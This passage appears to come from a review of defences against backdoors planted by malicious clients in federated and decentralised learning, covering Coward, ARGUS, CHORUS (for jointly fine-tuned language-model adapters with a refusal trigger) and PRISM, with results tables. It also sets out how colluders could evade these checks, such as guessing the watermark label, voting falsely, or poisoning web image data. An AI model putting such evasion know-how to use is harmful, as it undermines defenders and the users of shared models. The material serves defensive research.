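*Coward* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reverses the test by using the interference between backdoors with different targets. In a preliminary experiment, Li and colleagues planted one backdoor in an image classifier and then another with a different trigger and label. The first backdoor then worked much less often than it did after ordinary further training, much as later triggers overwrote earlier ones in *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere*. They suggest that the model treats all triggers as belonging to one unfamiliar region, so a second trigger with the same label is consistent with what the model has learned about that region, but one with a new label replaces it.

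In Coward, the server therefore plants a watermark, a harmless backdoor that works on unrelated images. It gives those images fixed labels, adds a trigger to a fifth of them and trains the model to label the triggered ones "8". Honest clients mostly leave the watermark intact, but a client that plants a backdoor for another label tends to destroy it. The server rejects any client whose model gives the watermark's label to fewer than 5% of the triggered images. This makes the server less likely to reject an honest client because its model labels an unfamiliar image confidently.

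Li and colleagues tested both methods on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, ten per round. They also tested FoolsGold, which looks for similar updates. Each cell gives the share of malicious clients caught, followed by the share of honest clients wrongly flagged.

| Attackers | Malicious share | FoolsGold | BackdoorIndicator | Coward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same trigger and target | 30% | 100%, 34.2% | 99.2%, 29.5% | 100%, 6.7% |
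| Same trigger and target | 70% | 100%, 12.8% | 99.4%, 44.6% | 100%, 11.2% |
| Split trigger, same target | 30% | 100%, 32.9% | 98.2%, 18.4% | 100%, 9.7% |
| Split trigger, same target | 70% | 100%, 12.8% | 98.8%, 15.8% | 100%, 11.2% |
| Different triggers and targets | 30% | 37.5%, 48.4% | 97.8%, 39.4% | 98.7%, 7.1% |
| Different triggers and targets | 70% | 23.4%, 62.7% | 81.3%, 14.0% | 86.2%, 14.6% |

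All three methods caught colluders who shared a target more easily than attackers who did not. Neither planted-pattern method needs most clients to be honest, because the server tests each client separately. The paper reports in its text that Coward caught more than 99% of malicious clients throughout, but its table gives 86.2% in the hardest case.

When 70% of clients were malicious and BackdoorIndicator missed some colluders in one round, the others could quickly strengthen the backdoor. Li and colleagues add that the server's planted associations could then help preserve the backdoor, since patterns with the same target reinforce each other.

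Coward should have the opposite difficulty if the colluders' target is the watermark's label, because their backdoor would help the watermark survive. In the main tests, the attackers targeted label 0. The server can choose its label secretly, but an attacker can guess it and plant a copy of the watermark. When the attacker changed the guess every round, the share of malicious updates that Coward caught fell from 100% to 62.5%. The attack's success rate rose from about 10% without guessing to only 22.9%, because the copied watermark interfered with the attacker's own backdoor. Colluders could divide the possible labels among themselves so that one guess is always right, which might work better than a single changing guess.

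Both methods also require the server to test each client's model individually, which secure aggregation would prevent.

### Neighbours who compare what they find

In decentralised learning, each node sends the same model to several neighbours. *Your Neighbors Know* (Biswas, Boutet and colleagues, 2026) uses this in a defence called ARGUS. A node tries to reconstruct a trigger from each model it receives by searching for a small pattern that makes the model give one label to most images. If it finds one, it asks the sender's other neighbours what they found. It rejects the model if enough of them report a similar pattern.

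The comparison is necessary because an honest node with many pictures of birds may send a model biased towards the label "bird", which a neighbour can mistake for a backdoor. False triggers depend on the data of the node that reconstructs them, so they differ between neighbours, while reconstructions of a real trigger tend to be similar. In tests on three image datasets, ARGUS reduced attack success from over 70% to below 7%, and accuracy stayed within five points of a defence given the attackers' identities.

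Colluders can answer falsely to protect a fellow attacker or to confirm a false alarm about an honest node. The required number of confirmations and each node's number of honest neighbours must therefore both exceed the expected number of malicious neighbours. ARGUS compares several reconstructions from one sender's model, but it does not use the further clue that reconstructions from two colluders' models should match.

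This approach adjusts pixels and has no direct equivalent for text. *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) presents CHORUS, a defence for groups that train a language model together. Each node trains an adapter, a small set of weights added to a fixed model, and exchanges it with its neighbours. The attacker wants the others' models to refuse any request that contains a trigger word.

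CHORUS judges an adapter by its behavior rather than its similarity to other adapters. In the first test, a node writes a prompt with a few worked examples, one of which pairs an odd word with a refusal, and then sends a new request containing the same word. Backdoored adapters copy the refusal much more readily than clean ones, even when the odd word is not the attacker's trigger. Each node that received the adapter runs 30 such prompts, and the nodes reject the adapter if a majority of them get refusals more than 25% of the time.

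The second test looks for a memorised refusal. The receivers collect phrases that the adapter tends to produce and measure how much more likely each phrase becomes when the prompt contains it as an example. An adapter that has already memorised the phrase hardly changes. If Δ is the average increase in log-probability per token, a node rejects the sender's adapter when

Δ(sender) / Δ(receiver) < 0.1

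for any tested phrase. The receiver's own adapter provides the comparison. In the experiments the ratio never exceeded 0.024 for attackers' phrases and never fell below 0.110 for honest nodes.

Without a defence, one attacker among 16 nodes succeeded on 48% to 63% of triggered requests to its neighbours. CHORUS reduced this to at most 2.2%. It caught every poisoned adapter in every round and rejected at most 4.7% of honest ones. AlignIns, a method that compares adapters with one another, rejected more than a third of the honest adapters and in one setting missed a quarter of the poisoned ones. However, CHORUS made training three to four times slower.

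Biswas and colleagues also tried two and three attackers, in one run each, and CHORUS again caught every poisoned adapter. However, they gave each attacker only honest neighbours and each honest node at most one malicious neighbour, so no colluder voted on another colluder's adapter. With two colluders among three receivers, the vote would fail. The second test doesn't depend on votes, but it examines only four phrases, mostly those that the receivers report most often. Colluders could report false counts to push the real refusal off the list.

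### An auditor with a backdoor of its own

A defender can also check a finished model's answers against those of an independent model. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Internal Diagnosis to External Auditing*, do this with PRISM, which uses a vision-language model trained on images and text from many sources as the auditor. If the classifier labels a stickered stop sign "speed limit" and the auditor gives that label little support, PRISM returns the auditor's answer instead. PRISM adjusts the required level of support as it processes more images, because the auditor may be poorly suited to a specialised task. Over eleven attacks on CIFAR-10, PRISM reduced average attack success from 96.4% to 0.8%.

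Xu and colleagues then gave the auditor a backdoor too.

| Auditor's backdoor | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 0.2% |
| Different trigger from the classifier's | 0.8% |
| Same trigger, different target | 0.0% |
| Same trigger and target | 100% |

A different trigger raised attack success by only 0.6 points, because the auditor still identified the stop sign. With the same trigger and a different target, the auditor was also wrong, but its answer still contradicted the classifier's. PRISM failed only when both the trigger and the target matched. An attacker who had planted different triggers for the same target might also succeed by putting both on one image, but the four scenarios don't include this case.

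Xu and colleagues argue that a full match is unlikely because the attacker would have to compromise two models with separate origins. But colluders who publish images online might not need access to either developer. Han and colleagues cite research showing that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned images, by buying expired web domains. That is about 40,000 images, which may or may not be enough to backdoor an auditor.

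PRISM does not identify the trigger or the people who planted it. But if it rejects a stickered stop sign, that may be the first triggered image the defender has seen, and methods such as poison traceback need a triggered image to start.
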